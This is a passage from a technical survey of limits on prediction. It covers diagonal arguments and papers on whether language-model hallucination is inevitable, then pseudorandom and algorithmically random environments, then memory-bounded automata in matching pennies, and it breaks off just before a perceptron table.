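Hibbard calls the game an arms race in computational resources, because whichever side can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. But the proof covers only an enormous advantage. The winner runs about $2^{n+1}$ programs, so in round 100 it needs roughly $10^{30}$ times its opponent's time. The proposition doesn't imply that a side with twice the resources wins, and Hibbard used software trials to study more modest agents. As in matching pennies, truly random choices win half the rounds against any opponent, but pseudorandom choices, which a program calculates, lose to an opponent with enough extra time.

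### Language models against a listable class

Several recent papers apply these proofs to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false or nonsensical statements. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method can eliminate hallucination. It treats a model as a total program that maps questions to answers, and truth as a computable function $f$ that gives each question's one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from $f$ on some question.

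Their Theorem 2 constructs, for any listable class of models, one computable $f$ on which every model in the class fails infinitely often. All existing language models belong to such a class, because they run in polynomial time. A model changes as it trains, so the list $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ has a separate entry for each model after each number of training examples. The proof defines the correct answer to question $i$ as any text that differs from the answers of $h_0, \ldots, h_i$. This isn't circular, even though the training examples come from $f$, because $h_i$ was trained on at most $i$ examples, and the construction has already fixed those by the time it reaches question $i$.

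Models do worse here than in the prediction game. Entry $k$ is wrong on question $k$ and every later question, so its accuracy falls to zero. This is possible because there are infinitely many texts to choose from. With yes/no questions, if two models disagreed, neither answer would make both wrong, and the gambling method's 50% would be the best result available.

The inference from these theorems to real models is weak. Xu and colleagues reason that hallucination must occur in the real world because their formal world is part of it. But $f$ depends on the models' outputs, not on what the questions mean. If $h_0$ correctly answers the first question, "What is the sum of binary numbers 10 and 11?", with "101", then $f$ makes some other answer "correct". The theorem shows that no model in the class is right for every possible $f$, but it leaves open whether a model could be right about the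 actual facts.

Xu and colleagues have a better argument in their list of specific hard tasks. Printing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least $2^n$ steps. Deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of adding whole numbers, are true takes at least about $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps for some constant $c$. Nobody designed these tasks to defeat a model, and no polynomial-time model can do them correctly for all inputs. As they acknowledge, a model could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

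Their Theorem 3 extends the claim to every computable model, but with a different $f$ for each, so this is again the per-agent claim. They consider it inapplicable to models that use databases, search engines or other tools, because these provide information about $f$ beyond the training examples. Whether this exemption holds depends on the tool. A calculator is a computable procedure, so a model with a calculator is another total program and has its own diagonal function. A database helps only if it contains answers from that $f$.

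### Rare errors and frequent ones

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. They first strengthen it by proving that a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model fail on infinitely many questions. This universal claim holds only because the assignment is incomputable, so no computable agent can have it hard-coded.

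Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth still errs less than once in a million uses. They prove that suitable training can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the questions are. They conclude that practical failures come from the data or the algorithm, and that diagonal arguments cannot explain them.

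The first half of their reply is correct about Xu's theorems, since failing infinitely often is compatible with almost perfect accuracy in use. But the positive result assumes nothing about the true answers, so the answer to one question carries no information about any other. Such a guarantee therefore requires data covering nearly everything users will ask. There are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so "enough data" could mean an impossible amount unless users' questions are highly repetitive.

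Their reply also depends on who chooses the questions. Users don't usually pick questions to make a model fail, but in the prediction game the environment picks the sequence, every round counts equally, and errors make up half the rounds. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a related game in which an algorithm has to produce valid strings of an unknown language. The algorithm may make infinitely many errors, but only at a limited rate. The paper finds that raising this limit makes more collections of languages learnable. For some collections no rate is high enough, because an adversary can keep any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

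### Language models and the time hierarchy

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on running time instead. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of $N$ tokens, each represented by a list of $d$ numbers, one pass through the model takes about $N^2 d$ operations. They found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens, regardless of content. They state in Theorem 1 that if a prompt contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, with $n$ less than $N$, a model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They cite the time hierarchy theorem in the proof. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

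The theorem fails as stated, even for a single pass. One of the paper's examples is matrix multiplication. The usual method takes $n^3$ multiplications for two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. Two $100 \times 100$ tables contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt length $N$ is at least about 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the tables takes a million multiplications, far fewer than $N^2$, which is at least about 400 million even before multiplying by $d$.

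The argument also treats the time taken by one method as the time the task requires. Sikka and Sikka say that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. They exclude shortcuts by assumption, but a standard method that builds up the best routes through smaller groups of cities takes about $20^2 \cdot 2^{20}$ steps, or 420 million, far fewer than the 109 billion operations in their own 17-token measurement. Counting operations therefore doesn't rule out a model finding the answer in one pass, though it doesn't show that a model can. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but it doesn't show that checking for the shortest route is one of them.

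Longer reasoning weakens the argument further. Many models now write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and each token they write takes another pass through the model. By Sikka and Sikka's own formula, a model that writes as many tokens as the prompt contains performs on the order of $N^3 d$ operations. They give two reasons why this doesn't help, the first being that each pass has the same limit as before. But a limit on each step doesn't limit the whole calculation. An ordinary processor also does very little in one step and can still multiply large tables. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model carries out thousands of steps without a mistake.

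Their second reason is that models can write only a limited number of tokens, often far fewer than a task requires. This is sound, and they support it with a study by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models break down on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model with a lower token limit can't write it all out.

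But a program of a few lines can print those moves, and a model with a code interpreter can write and run that program. The running time of the whole system then includes the interpreter's time, which $N^2 d$ does not cover. Theorem 1 explicitly covers agents built on language models, so tool use is a counterexample to it. Sikka and Sikka allow that several models working together can do more than a single model can, and they mention composite systems as a remedy.

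A version of the claim does hold if the limit is instead a fixed computation budget for everything a system does, including reasoning and tools. The time hierarchy theorem gives problems that the system cannot solve within that budget. The gambling construction adds yes/no questions on which every deterministic system within the budget ends up with 50% accuracy. The budget depends on how much computation people are willing to pay for, and a larger one raises the limit on what a system can solve.

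## Random and pseudorandom environments

The environments that held agents to 50% accuracy all had to run the agents' programs. An environment that emits a fair coin toss in each round has the same effect without running any program. The earlier tosses contain no information about the next one, so every guess has an even chance of being right, however much the agent computes beforehand.

### Many predictors at once

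Over a limited number of rounds, a predictor can still beat 50% by luck, and with many predictors a few are bound to. Take one predictor and $T$ rounds. After any history the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the predictor's successes and failures are themselves a series of independent fair coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, gives a chance of at most $e^{-2s^2/T}$ that the predictor is right more than $T/2 + s$ times. The chance that this happens to at least one of $N$ predictors is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

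$$\Pr[\text{some predictor is right more than } T/2 + s \text{ times}] \le N e^{-2s^2/T}$$

For $N = 2^{20}$ (about a million) and $T = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side falls just below 1% at $s = 304$. So with 99% probability, none of the million predictors is right in more than 5,304 rounds, about 53% of the total.

The margin $s$ grows only with the square root of $\log N$, so the bound is useful even for enormous collections. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and with 99% probability, every one of them guesses less than 51.9% of a million coin tosses correctly. Programs that never halt don't weaken the bound, because the environment doesn't run them and a missing guess can't be right. Against the same programs, Legg's environment might give no guarantee until an astronomically late round.

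If a random string defeats all these programs with positive probability, then at least one particular string defeats them all. By the same calculation, there is a string of about 35,000 bits on which no predictor shorter than 1,000 bits is right more than 60% of the time. A computable environment could store this string and defeat those predictors, but only for 35,000 rounds. A predictor long enough to store the string would be right in all of those rounds.

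### One sequence against every computable predictor

An environment can defeat all computable predictors forever if its sequence may be incomputable. Per Martin-Löf defined a suitable kind of sequence in 1966. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a sequence is algorithmically random if it passes every computable test of randomness. Equivalently, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$,

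$$K(x_1 \ldots x_n) \ge n - c$$

Here $K$ is defined using only programs that mark their own end. No program can print an algorithmically random sequence, because a 5,000-bit program that did so would describe the first million bits in little more than 5,000 bits. An infinite series of fair coin tosses is algorithmically random with probability 1.

Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, proves that a sequence is random exactly when no effective predictor can outperform a constant fifty-fifty forecast by an unbounded amount. The accuracy of every computable predictor on such a sequence must therefore converge to 50%. Otherwise a gambler could win without limit by betting with or against the predictor's guesses, as in the gambling construction, and this strategy would amount to a predictor of the kind Schubert rules out. So if we allow incomputable environments, the universal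 claim is true in a strong sense, because a single fixed sequence limits every computable predictor to 50% accuracy in the long run.

Even an incomputable universal predictor of Solomonoff's kind, which learns every computable sequence, has only a bounded total gain on an algorithmically random one.

An incomputable sequence need not be this hard to predict. If a sequence has the bits of an algorithmically random sequence at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0s everywhere else, the accuracy of "always 0" still approaches 100%. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii, 2009) measures a sequence by the long-run error rate of the best predictors in a class, and proves that every rate from 0 to 1/2 occurs. It conjectures that almost all sequences have a rate of 1/2. For computable predictors, this follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Each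 predictor's accuracy on coin tosses converges to 50% with probability 1, and because there are only countably many programs, with probability 1 this holds for all of them at once.

### Hard environments and hopeless ones

Coin tosses are a weak test because they defeat good and bad predictors alike. A predictor that always guesses 0 does as well in the long run as one that runs every known statistical test. If a million predictors guess independently for 10,000 rounds, the best of them will probably be right about 52.4% of the time through luck, and it will probably fall back to about 50% on the next 10,000 tosses.

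Every agent is optimal in the coin-tossing environment by Lattimore and Hutter's standard, because no agent can expect to score more than one half per round. Failure on a diagonal sequence is more informative, because a somewhat longer or slower agent can be right in every round. A fixed algorithmically random sequence also has a right answer in every round, but no computable agent can keep predicting it correctly forever.

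*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of secret code. In a one-time pad, Alice and Bob privately share a long table of random bits, and Bob encrypts a message by flipping each bit where the table has a 1. An eavesdropper sees bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so no amount of computation helps. In the other kind of code, a short secret key is enough to read every message. Kearns and Valiant call the eavesdropper's problem "fair" in this case because a small solution exists, even if it is hard to find.

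An environment based on the one-time pad is hopeless, while one based on a short key is merely hard.

### Stretching a short key

A pseudorandom generator produces an environment that is hard to predict but looks impossible to predict. It is a fast program that stretches a random key of $b$ bits into a much longer string. The generator is secure if no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $b$ can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than $1/b^c$ for every $c$. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced such generators in 1982. In the same year, Andrew Yao showed that a generator is secure exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

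One direction of Yao's result is simple. A successful predictor is also a test for the generator, since we can run the predictor on a string and check whether its accuracy exceeds 50%.

The other direction turns a test into a predictor. Suppose a test accepts 60% of the generator's 1,000-bit strings but only 50% of random ones. Mixed strings begin with $i$ bits from the generator and continue with coin tosses. As $i$ goes from 0 to 1,000, the acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points, so at some position a single extra generator bit must raise it by at least 0.01 percentage points. To predict that bit from the ones before it, the predictor fills the position with a coin toss, completes the string with more tosses, and runs the test. If the test accepts, the predictor guesses the bit that was tossed; otherwise it guesses the opposite. This guess is right at least 50.01% of the time, a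 tiny advantage that is not negligible in the technical sense.

Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on a random input. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. Finzi and colleagues mention a generator in the software library JAX that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the key.

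An environment of this kind can use much less computation than the agents it defeats. Suppose a generator with a $b$-bit key takes $b^2$ steps per bit of output, which is a million steps for a 1,000-bit key. If the generator is secure and the key is long enough, agents that take $b^5$ steps per guess, or $10^{15}$ for the same key, still do no better than chance. The gambling construction, by contrast, needed about $k$ times as many steps in round $k$ as the agents it opposed.

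### Why one fixed key is not enough

The generator's guarantee holds for a key chosen at random and kept secret. But for any fixed key, there is an agent with that key hard-coded. If the key is 128 bits long, this agent needs only the generator's program and 128 more bits, and it runs about as fast as the environment.

A better generator could not avoid this, because for any fixed environment that runs within the agents' time limit, there is a hard-coded agent that also runs within that limit.

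An agent that doesn't know the key can search for it. If it predicts each bit by majority vote among the keys that fit the earlier bits, it makes at most 128 errors on a 128-bit key, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining keys. This is difficult because the agent starts with $2^{128}$ keys, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Such a search also succeeds against a fixed key if the agents' time limit keeps growing. An agent with $k^2$ steps in round $k$ has $2^{128}$ steps in round $2^{64}$, and it can complete the search some time after that. The generator's guarantee covers only a number of rounds polynomial in $b$, so it doesn't extend this far.

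A bound on program length can exclude an agent with the key hard-coded. Suppose the environment draws a 1,000-bit key at random, and any given program that runs within some generous time limit has at most a $2^{-300}$ chance of beating 51% over a long run. This is stronger than the standard assumption that the chance is negligible. There are fewer than $2^{290}$ programs shorter than 290 bits, so all those within the time limit fail for all but about one key in a thousand. A single environment that has a fixed key and takes little compute to run would then defeat all agents that are both fast and much shorter than its key.

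### Simple rules that no fast learner can find

Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are hard to learn in this way. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives examples labelled by an unknown rule and has to produce a program that labels new ones. Weak learning only requires the program to beat 50% accuracy by one over some polynomial.

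An agent can get enough examples to learn a rule, but finding a rule that fits them may take far too long. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that brute-force search can learn any finite set of rules from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. By its formula, about 9,300 examples are enough to pick out one of $2^{128}$ rules with 99% accuracy and 99% confidence.

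In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built pseudorandom functions, in which a short key determines a random-looking answer to every possible question. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that a fast learner that did noticeably better than chance on new questions could distinguish such a function from a truly random one, where known answers give no information about the others. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) extends the argument from the full range of questions to any set with more than polynomially many.

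This shows that some small circuits are hard to learn, but it leaves open whether simpler kinds of rule are hard to learn too. Kearns and Valiant used codes such as RSA to answer this. In RSA, Alice multiplies two secret primes to get a number $N$, and publishes $N$ with an exponent $e$. Anyone can encrypt a number $x$ as $x^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$. Alice decrypts the result by raising it to a secret power $d$, again mod $N$.

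A toy case uses the primes 5 and 11, so $N = 55$, with $e = 3$ and $d = 27$. The number 7 encrypts to $343 \bmod 55 = 13$, and 8 encrypts to 17. The learning task is to tell from the encrypted number whether the original was odd, so the label of 13 is 1 and the label of 17 is 0. Anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like by choosing numbers and encrypting them. Earlier work by Alexi and colleagues had shown that guessing this label slightly better than chance is enough to recover the whole number, so a fast weak learner would break RSA.

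Anyone who has the key can state the rule briefly. Kearns and Valiant include in each example the remainders of the encrypted number's 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and later powers, up to a fixed limit. For 13, the first five remainders on division by 55 are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. The key is $27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16$, so decryption multiplies 13, 4, 36 and 31 and takes the remainder on division by 55, which is 7. The listed powers don't help an eavesdropper, who could calculate them anyway. They reduce decryption to multiplying a selection of numbers and taking a remainder, which a very shallow circuit can do.

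Kearns and Valiant conclude from this that no polynomial-time algorithm can even weakly learn all small Boolean formulae, all small finite automata, or all small threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth, which resemble simple neural networks. The result holds for any form of answer the learner gives, as long as the answer is quick to evaluate. The proof assumes that breaking RSA, or solving related problems about factoring, is hard. A large quantum computer could solve these problems, so the proof applies only to learners on ordinary computers.

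Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a converse argument that if fast tests could distinguish every candidate generator's output from random at all large enough key lengths, then fast learners could gain at least a small advantage on small circuits drawn from any efficiently generated distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that cryptographic assumptions make a randomly drawn rule hard to learn, while a proof of unlearnability requires only that the worst rule in the class be hard. An environment with a random key needs the stronger guarantee that a randomly drawn rule is hard.

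An environment that defeats all fast predictors may still let a fast agent do some other task. Assuming one-way functions exist, *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) constructs a class of rules that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict round by round with few mistakes, although learning to generate samples from it is easy.

### What a bounded observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. For data $X$ and a time limit, they look for the probabilistic model $P$ that minimises

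$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among all models that run within the limit. The first term, the length of the best model's program, is what they call epiplexity, and it measures the structure the observer can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

A million bits from a secure pseudorandom generator with a 1,000-bit key have at most 1,000 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines them all. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, a generator's output has almost the maximum entropy, which here would be about a million bits, and an epiplexity close to a small constant. Coin tosses have nearly the same two values, so a polynomial-time observer can learn about as little from the pseudorandom environment as from the random one. Only an observer with time to search the keys can benefit from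 the difference.

A test that separates fast agents from one another needs structure that only some of them can find within the time limit. Conway's Game of Life may provide it. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the grid cell by cell, while one with limited time has to learn about the patterns that emerge, such as the small shapes that travel across the grid. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity, their measure of such structure, can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. They concede that this is far less than the growth seen in some natural data.

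## Proofs about memory: one opponent against every small automaton

When "size" means memory, for each size bound there is one environment that defeats every agent within it. In a simple guessing game, one fixed opponent can win all but finitely many rounds against every strategy with $n$ internal states. The smallest such opponent has about $2^n$ states, up to a factor polynomial in $n$.

### Copying the last move

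A finite automaton is a strategy with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. The automaton's size is its number of states, so $m$ bits of memory allow $2^m$ states. This measure ignores the length of the table and the effort of designing it. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, separates the complexity of carrying out a strategy from the complexity of choosing one, and measures only the first.

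The game is odds and evens, also called matching pennies. The matcher wins a round if the two players' bits are equal; otherwise the other player wins. Here the matcher is the larger automaton and acts as the environment. It would need the same number of states to mismatch, because flipping all its moves turns one task into the other.

A matcher that starts with 0 and then copies the opponent's last move needs two states:

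| State | Move | Next state if the opponent plays 0 | Next state if the opponent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1 | A | B |

There are only two one-state opponents, "always 0" and "always 1". The copier wins every round against "always 0" and loses only the first round against "always 1". A one-state matcher always makes the same move, so it can't beat both. Two is therefore the smallest number of states that can beat every one-state opponent.

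A two-state opponent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on beats the copier in every round, because the copier answers with 0, 1, 0, 1. A matcher that plays the opposite of the opponent's last move would beat this alternating opponent but lose to both constant ones. To beat them all, a matcher has to find out which opponent it faces.

### Trying every opponent in turn

There are $n^{2n+1}2^n$ automata with $n$ labelled states: $n$ choices of initial state, $n$ choices for each of the $2n$ entries in the table, and two possible moves in each state. This gives 128 automata for $n = 2$ and about $10^{24}$ for $n = 10$.

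Ben-Porath's first theorem shows that one automaton can beat every automaton with $n$ states. The designer takes the opponents one at a time and plays each against the automaton built so far. Either the automaton eventually wins every round, or it loses a round for which its transition table has no next state yet. In the second case, the designer knows the opponent's current state from following the match, so he adds $n$ new states that mirror the opponent's behaviour from there, and this opponent never wins again. The additions don't affect earlier opponents, because their matches never use the new table entry.

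Each opponent adds at most $n$ states, so $n^{2n+2}2^n$ states are enough. That is 256 for $n = 2$ and about $10^{25}$ for $n = 10$.

### A moderate advantage gains almost nothing

Ben-Porath's main theorem concerns larger players that fall well short of this size. Let the smaller player have $n$ states and the larger one $m(n) \ge n$. If

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\ln m(n)}{n} = 0$$

then the value of the repeated game converges to the value of a single round. The value is the average result that each side can guarantee when both may pick their automata at random before play begins. In odds and evens it corresponds to winning half the rounds. Even $n^{100}$ states therefore bring no lasting advantage once $n$ is large enough.

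The smaller player can defend itself by drawing $n$ random bits and repeating them forever, whatever the opponent does. This takes $n$ states arranged in a ring. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a short proof that the defence works. The proof divides the game into blocks of $n$ rounds. The larger automaton carries only its current state from one block to the next. From any one starting state, its moves during a block are guesses about fair coin tosses, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it does well. There are only $m$ starting states, so the chance that any of them does well is at most $m$ times the bound for one.

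For example, suppose the smaller automaton repeats 1,000 random bits against an automaton with a million states. From a given starting state, the larger automaton's chance of winning more than 600 rounds in a block is at most $e^{-20}$. The chance that this happens from at least one of the million starting states is therefore at most about 0.2%. So with probability at least about 99.8%, the larger automaton never wins more than 600 rounds in a block, even though the same 1,000 bits repeat forever.

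An automaton with a million states can store only 20 bits, and the random string contains 1,000. An automaton that could store any such string would need $2^{1000}$ states.

The difficulty is memory, because learning to predict the opponent takes few rounds. A program with unlimited memory could predict a ten-state opponent by majority vote among all the ten-state automata that fit the moves so far, and it would lose at most 79 rounds.

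### Holding small automata near one half

An environment needs far less memory if it only has to keep small automata near 50%. Neyman shows that if $m \log m$ grows more slowly than $n$, one fixed sequence of period $n$ holds all $m$-state automata close to the value of the game. As with short programs, there are so few $m$-state automata that some string of random bits defeats them all.

There are about $e^{995}$ automata with $m = 100$ states. Each has a chance of at most $e^{-1000}$ of correctly guessing more than 60% of 50,000 coin tosses, so there is a string of 50,000 bits on which no 100-state automaton guesses more than 60% correctly. The same limit applies each time the string repeats, because an automaton that begins the second pass in a new state is equivalent to another automaton already counted.

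This environment needs 50,000 states, and an agent with 50,000 states could predict it perfectly. An environment that wins nearly every round against all 100-state agents needs about $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) states.

### Playing as if clairvoyant

In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) determine how many states a player needs to do as well as if it knew the other's move in advance. In odds and evens, it needs about $2^n$ states against an opponent with $n$. Neyman had already shown that with $2.001^n$ states, the larger player's share of wins approaches 100% as $n$ grows, if it can choose its automaton at random.

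Neyman's automaton consists of a long series of attempts. Each attempt contains a random guess at the opponent's next $n$ moves and a random point to jump back to afterwards. The automaton plays the guessed moves, and after a wrong guess it moves on to the next attempt.

All $n$ guesses are right with probability $2^{-n}$. After $n$ correct guesses, the opponent has been in $n+1$ states in succession, so it must have repeated one. While it keeps losing, its next state depends only on its current one, so the repetition means it has entered a cycle. The random jump has at least a 1 in $n$ chance of returning to the matching point in the guessed moves, after which the larger automaton wins every round.

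Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability at least $1/(n2^n)$. With $Cn2^n$ attempts, the chance that all fail is at most $e^{-C}$. Each attempt takes $n$ states, so the automaton has $Cn^2 2^n$ states. The exponential factor arises because the automaton must store enough guesses to include a right one, with a new attempt ready after each failure.

Neyman and Spencer show that the larger player still wins nearly every round just below the threshold, with about $1.999^n$ states. It accepts guesses with a few errors, so many more strings qualify and it needs fewer attempts.

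A smaller base leaves a lasting loss. If the larger player has $b^n$ states, with $b$ between 1 and 2, the argument implies that its share of lost rounds $D$ (when below one half) satisfies, in the limit,

$$-D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D) \ge 1 - \log_2 b$$

The larger player then loses at least about 0.9% of rounds with $1.9^n$ states, 8.4% with $1.5^n$ and 28.5% with $1.1^n$. This half of the result relies on a theorem from a paper by Neyman that was still forthcoming. It is not known whether the larger player can keep its losses this low. Neyman conjectures that the share of wins converges to a limit for all but at most one value of $b$.

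### One automaton for every opponent

A randomly drawn automaton beats any given opponent with high probability, but an environment fixed in advance has to beat them all. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that an automaton needs at least $2^n(1 - o(1))$ states to win all but finitely many rounds against every $n$-state opponent, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. It also proves that $2^n \cdot r(n)$ states are enough for some polynomial $r$.

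The lower bound uses opponents that repeat an $n$-bit pattern for as long as they keep losing. To win forever, the larger automaton must cycle through states that play the same pattern. While it keeps winning, each of its states has only one successor, so two different cycles can't share a state. Each pattern therefore needs its own cycle of at least $n$ states.

Patterns that are rotations of one another count as one, and patterns that repeat a shorter one, such as 0101, don't count. For $n = 10$ this leaves 99 patterns, which require 990 states. A ten-state opponent can also play shorter patterns, and including them raises the bound to 1,966, a small improvement on Makarov's argument.

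For the upper bound, Makarov observes that the matcher needs information only about how the opponent behaves while losing, which is a path of states that eventually enters a loop. There are 18,434 such paths with up to ten states, compared with $10^{24}$ ten-state automata.

But these paths don't record what the opponent does after winning a round. When an attempt fails, the designer no longer knows which state the opponent will start the next attempt in, so Ben-Porath's method doesn't apply. Makarov instead includes many copies of every path in a random order. With enough copies, the probabilities of failing against each opponent add up to less than 1, so at least one order beats every opponent.

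For $n = 10$, this takes about 2,200 copies of each path and 380 million states in total. The same counting works for Neyman's random automaton. Some draw beats every opponent if $C$ is larger than the natural logarithm of the number of opponents, about 55.3 for $n = 10$. This automaton needs only about 5.7 million states. The result follows from Neyman's lemma but is not part of it.

An automaton whose number of states is $2^n$ times a polynomial in $n$ has $n + O(\log n)$ bits of memory, the same form as Legg's bound on program length. Its $n$-state opponents have only $\log_2 n$ bits each. An automaton with about 1,034 bits is enough against all 1,000-state opponents, which have about ten bits each. The automaton's memory records only its current state. The table that gives its next state has more than $2^{1000}$ rows, and the proof provides no quick way to calculate them.

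### Other zero-sum games

Both of Ben-Porath's theorems hold for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In this general setting, the larger player holds the smaller one to its maxmin instead of winning nearly every round. The maxmin is the best payoff the smaller player can secure if its opponent knows its move in advance.

If the players have $k$ and $h$ possible moves, Neyman and Spencer's threshold is near $\min(k,h)^n$, which is $3^n$ for rock-paper-scissors. A larger player of this size can reach the maxmin in every such game, and in some games an exponential with a smaller base isn't enough. Other games need far fewer states. One state is enough, for example, if each player has a move that is best whatever the other does. Neyman and Spencer leave open the exact requirement for each game.

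Their larger player draws its automaton at random. Makarov conjectures that a single fixed automaton also needs at most $\min(k,h)^n$ states, times a polynomial in $n$, $\log k$ and $\log h$. He thinks his proof probably extends to this case but wants to check it for pitfalls. For any fixed game, Neyman's construction and the counting argument appear to give the conjectured growth in $n$. The automaton can guess its own best replies instead of the opponent's moves, and there are at most $\min(k,h)$ of these replies. The counting argument doesn't show how the polynomial depends on $k$ and $h$.

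Makarov is less sure of a second conjecture. Suppose the matcher's designer knows everything about the opponent except its initial state. A standard argument shows that $n^2$ states are enough, but his calculations for $n$ from 1 to 4 suggest that $n$ states might be enough. He has no explanation for this and considers the numerical evidence unreliable.

The number of rounds needed to exploit a smaller opponent is also only partly understood. Neyman and Spencer report that a player with enough memory can outguess an $n$-state opponent if the number of rounds grows faster than $n \log n$. Neyman conjectures that with far fewer rounds, even unlimited memory gives no advantage. All these results fix the players' sizes in advance. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2018) let players choose their sizes and reduce their payoffs for each state they use. It is unclear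 whether a zero-sum game has a single equilibrium outcome under these rules.

### A short program for one opponent

Epstein (2024), in *Game Derandomization*, reverses the problem. He starts with a given opponent and looks for a simple player that gains an edge over it, where "simple" means having a short program rather than few states. He shows that, for a large enough number of rounds $N$, some deterministic player with a short program wins at least $\sqrt{N}$ more rounds than it loses against a given deterministic opponent.

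This total grows with $N$ but shrinks as a share of the rounds. In 10,000 rounds, a score of 100 means 5,050 wins, or 50.5%. In a million rounds, a score of 1,000 means winning only 50.05% of them.

The proof begins with a player that tosses coins. Its score reaches $\sqrt{N}$ about 16% of the time, so about 16% of all sequences of moves do this well against the opponent. Epstein uses a theorem that a set this large normally contains a member with a short program. The exception is when the opponent's program, possibly together with $N$, contains a lot of information about which programs halt. The length of the player's program is at most the number of bits of this information, up to logarithmic terms.

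Suppose the opponent plays 10,000 stored random bits. A hard-coded player wins every round but needs a program of about 10,000 bits. A simple pattern such as 0000… or 0101… has about a 16% chance of scoring 100 or more. Among 20 unrelated patterns, there is about a 97% chance that at least one does, and that pattern needs only a very short program.

Epstein also proves a version with time limits, under an unproven assumption about which problems small circuits can solve. If the opponent runs in polynomial time, a program of $O(\log N)$ bits plus a constant that depends on the opponent can construct a successful player in polynomial time.

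The player has an advantage because it is chosen after the opponent is fixed. Makarov's automaton needs an enormous number of states, but it can be built without knowing which $n$-state opponent it will face.

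## Experiments with predictors and learning agents

Most environments that defeat whole classes of agents are too large or too slow to build, but one that contradicts a single small predictor takes little compute to run. We know in advance that the predictor will be wrong in every round, so such experiments are useful for learning what the sequence looks like and how other agents perform on it.

### A network that is always wrong

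Zhu and Kinzel (1998), in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, extend the diagonal construction to show that if a predictor beats chance on one sequence, there is another, no more complicated, on which it falls short of chance by the same margin. We can build the second sequence by running the predictor on both and choosing each new bit so that the predictor is right exactly when it was wrong on the original. A predictor with 70% accuracy on the first sequence then has 30% on the second.

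The phrase "no more complicated" must be read as excluding the predictor's own program. Otherwise Legg's long predictors, which learn every sequence that has a short program, would be counterexamples. With that reading, the construction pairs off all strings of a given length, so every predictor's accuracy averages exactly 50% over those strings. Zhu and Kinzel conclude that a good predictor must rely on an assumption about which sequences are likely.

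Kinzel's *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* describes a perceptron, a simple neural network with one weight for each of the last $N$ bits. With bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, the perceptron multiplies each bit by its weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the sum as its guess for the next bit. After each round, a weight rises by a fixed step if the new bit equals the bit it multiplied, and falls by the same step if it doesn't.

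The table shows a perceptron with two weights and a step of 1, in an environment that always emits the opposite of the perceptron's guess. The newest bit comes first.

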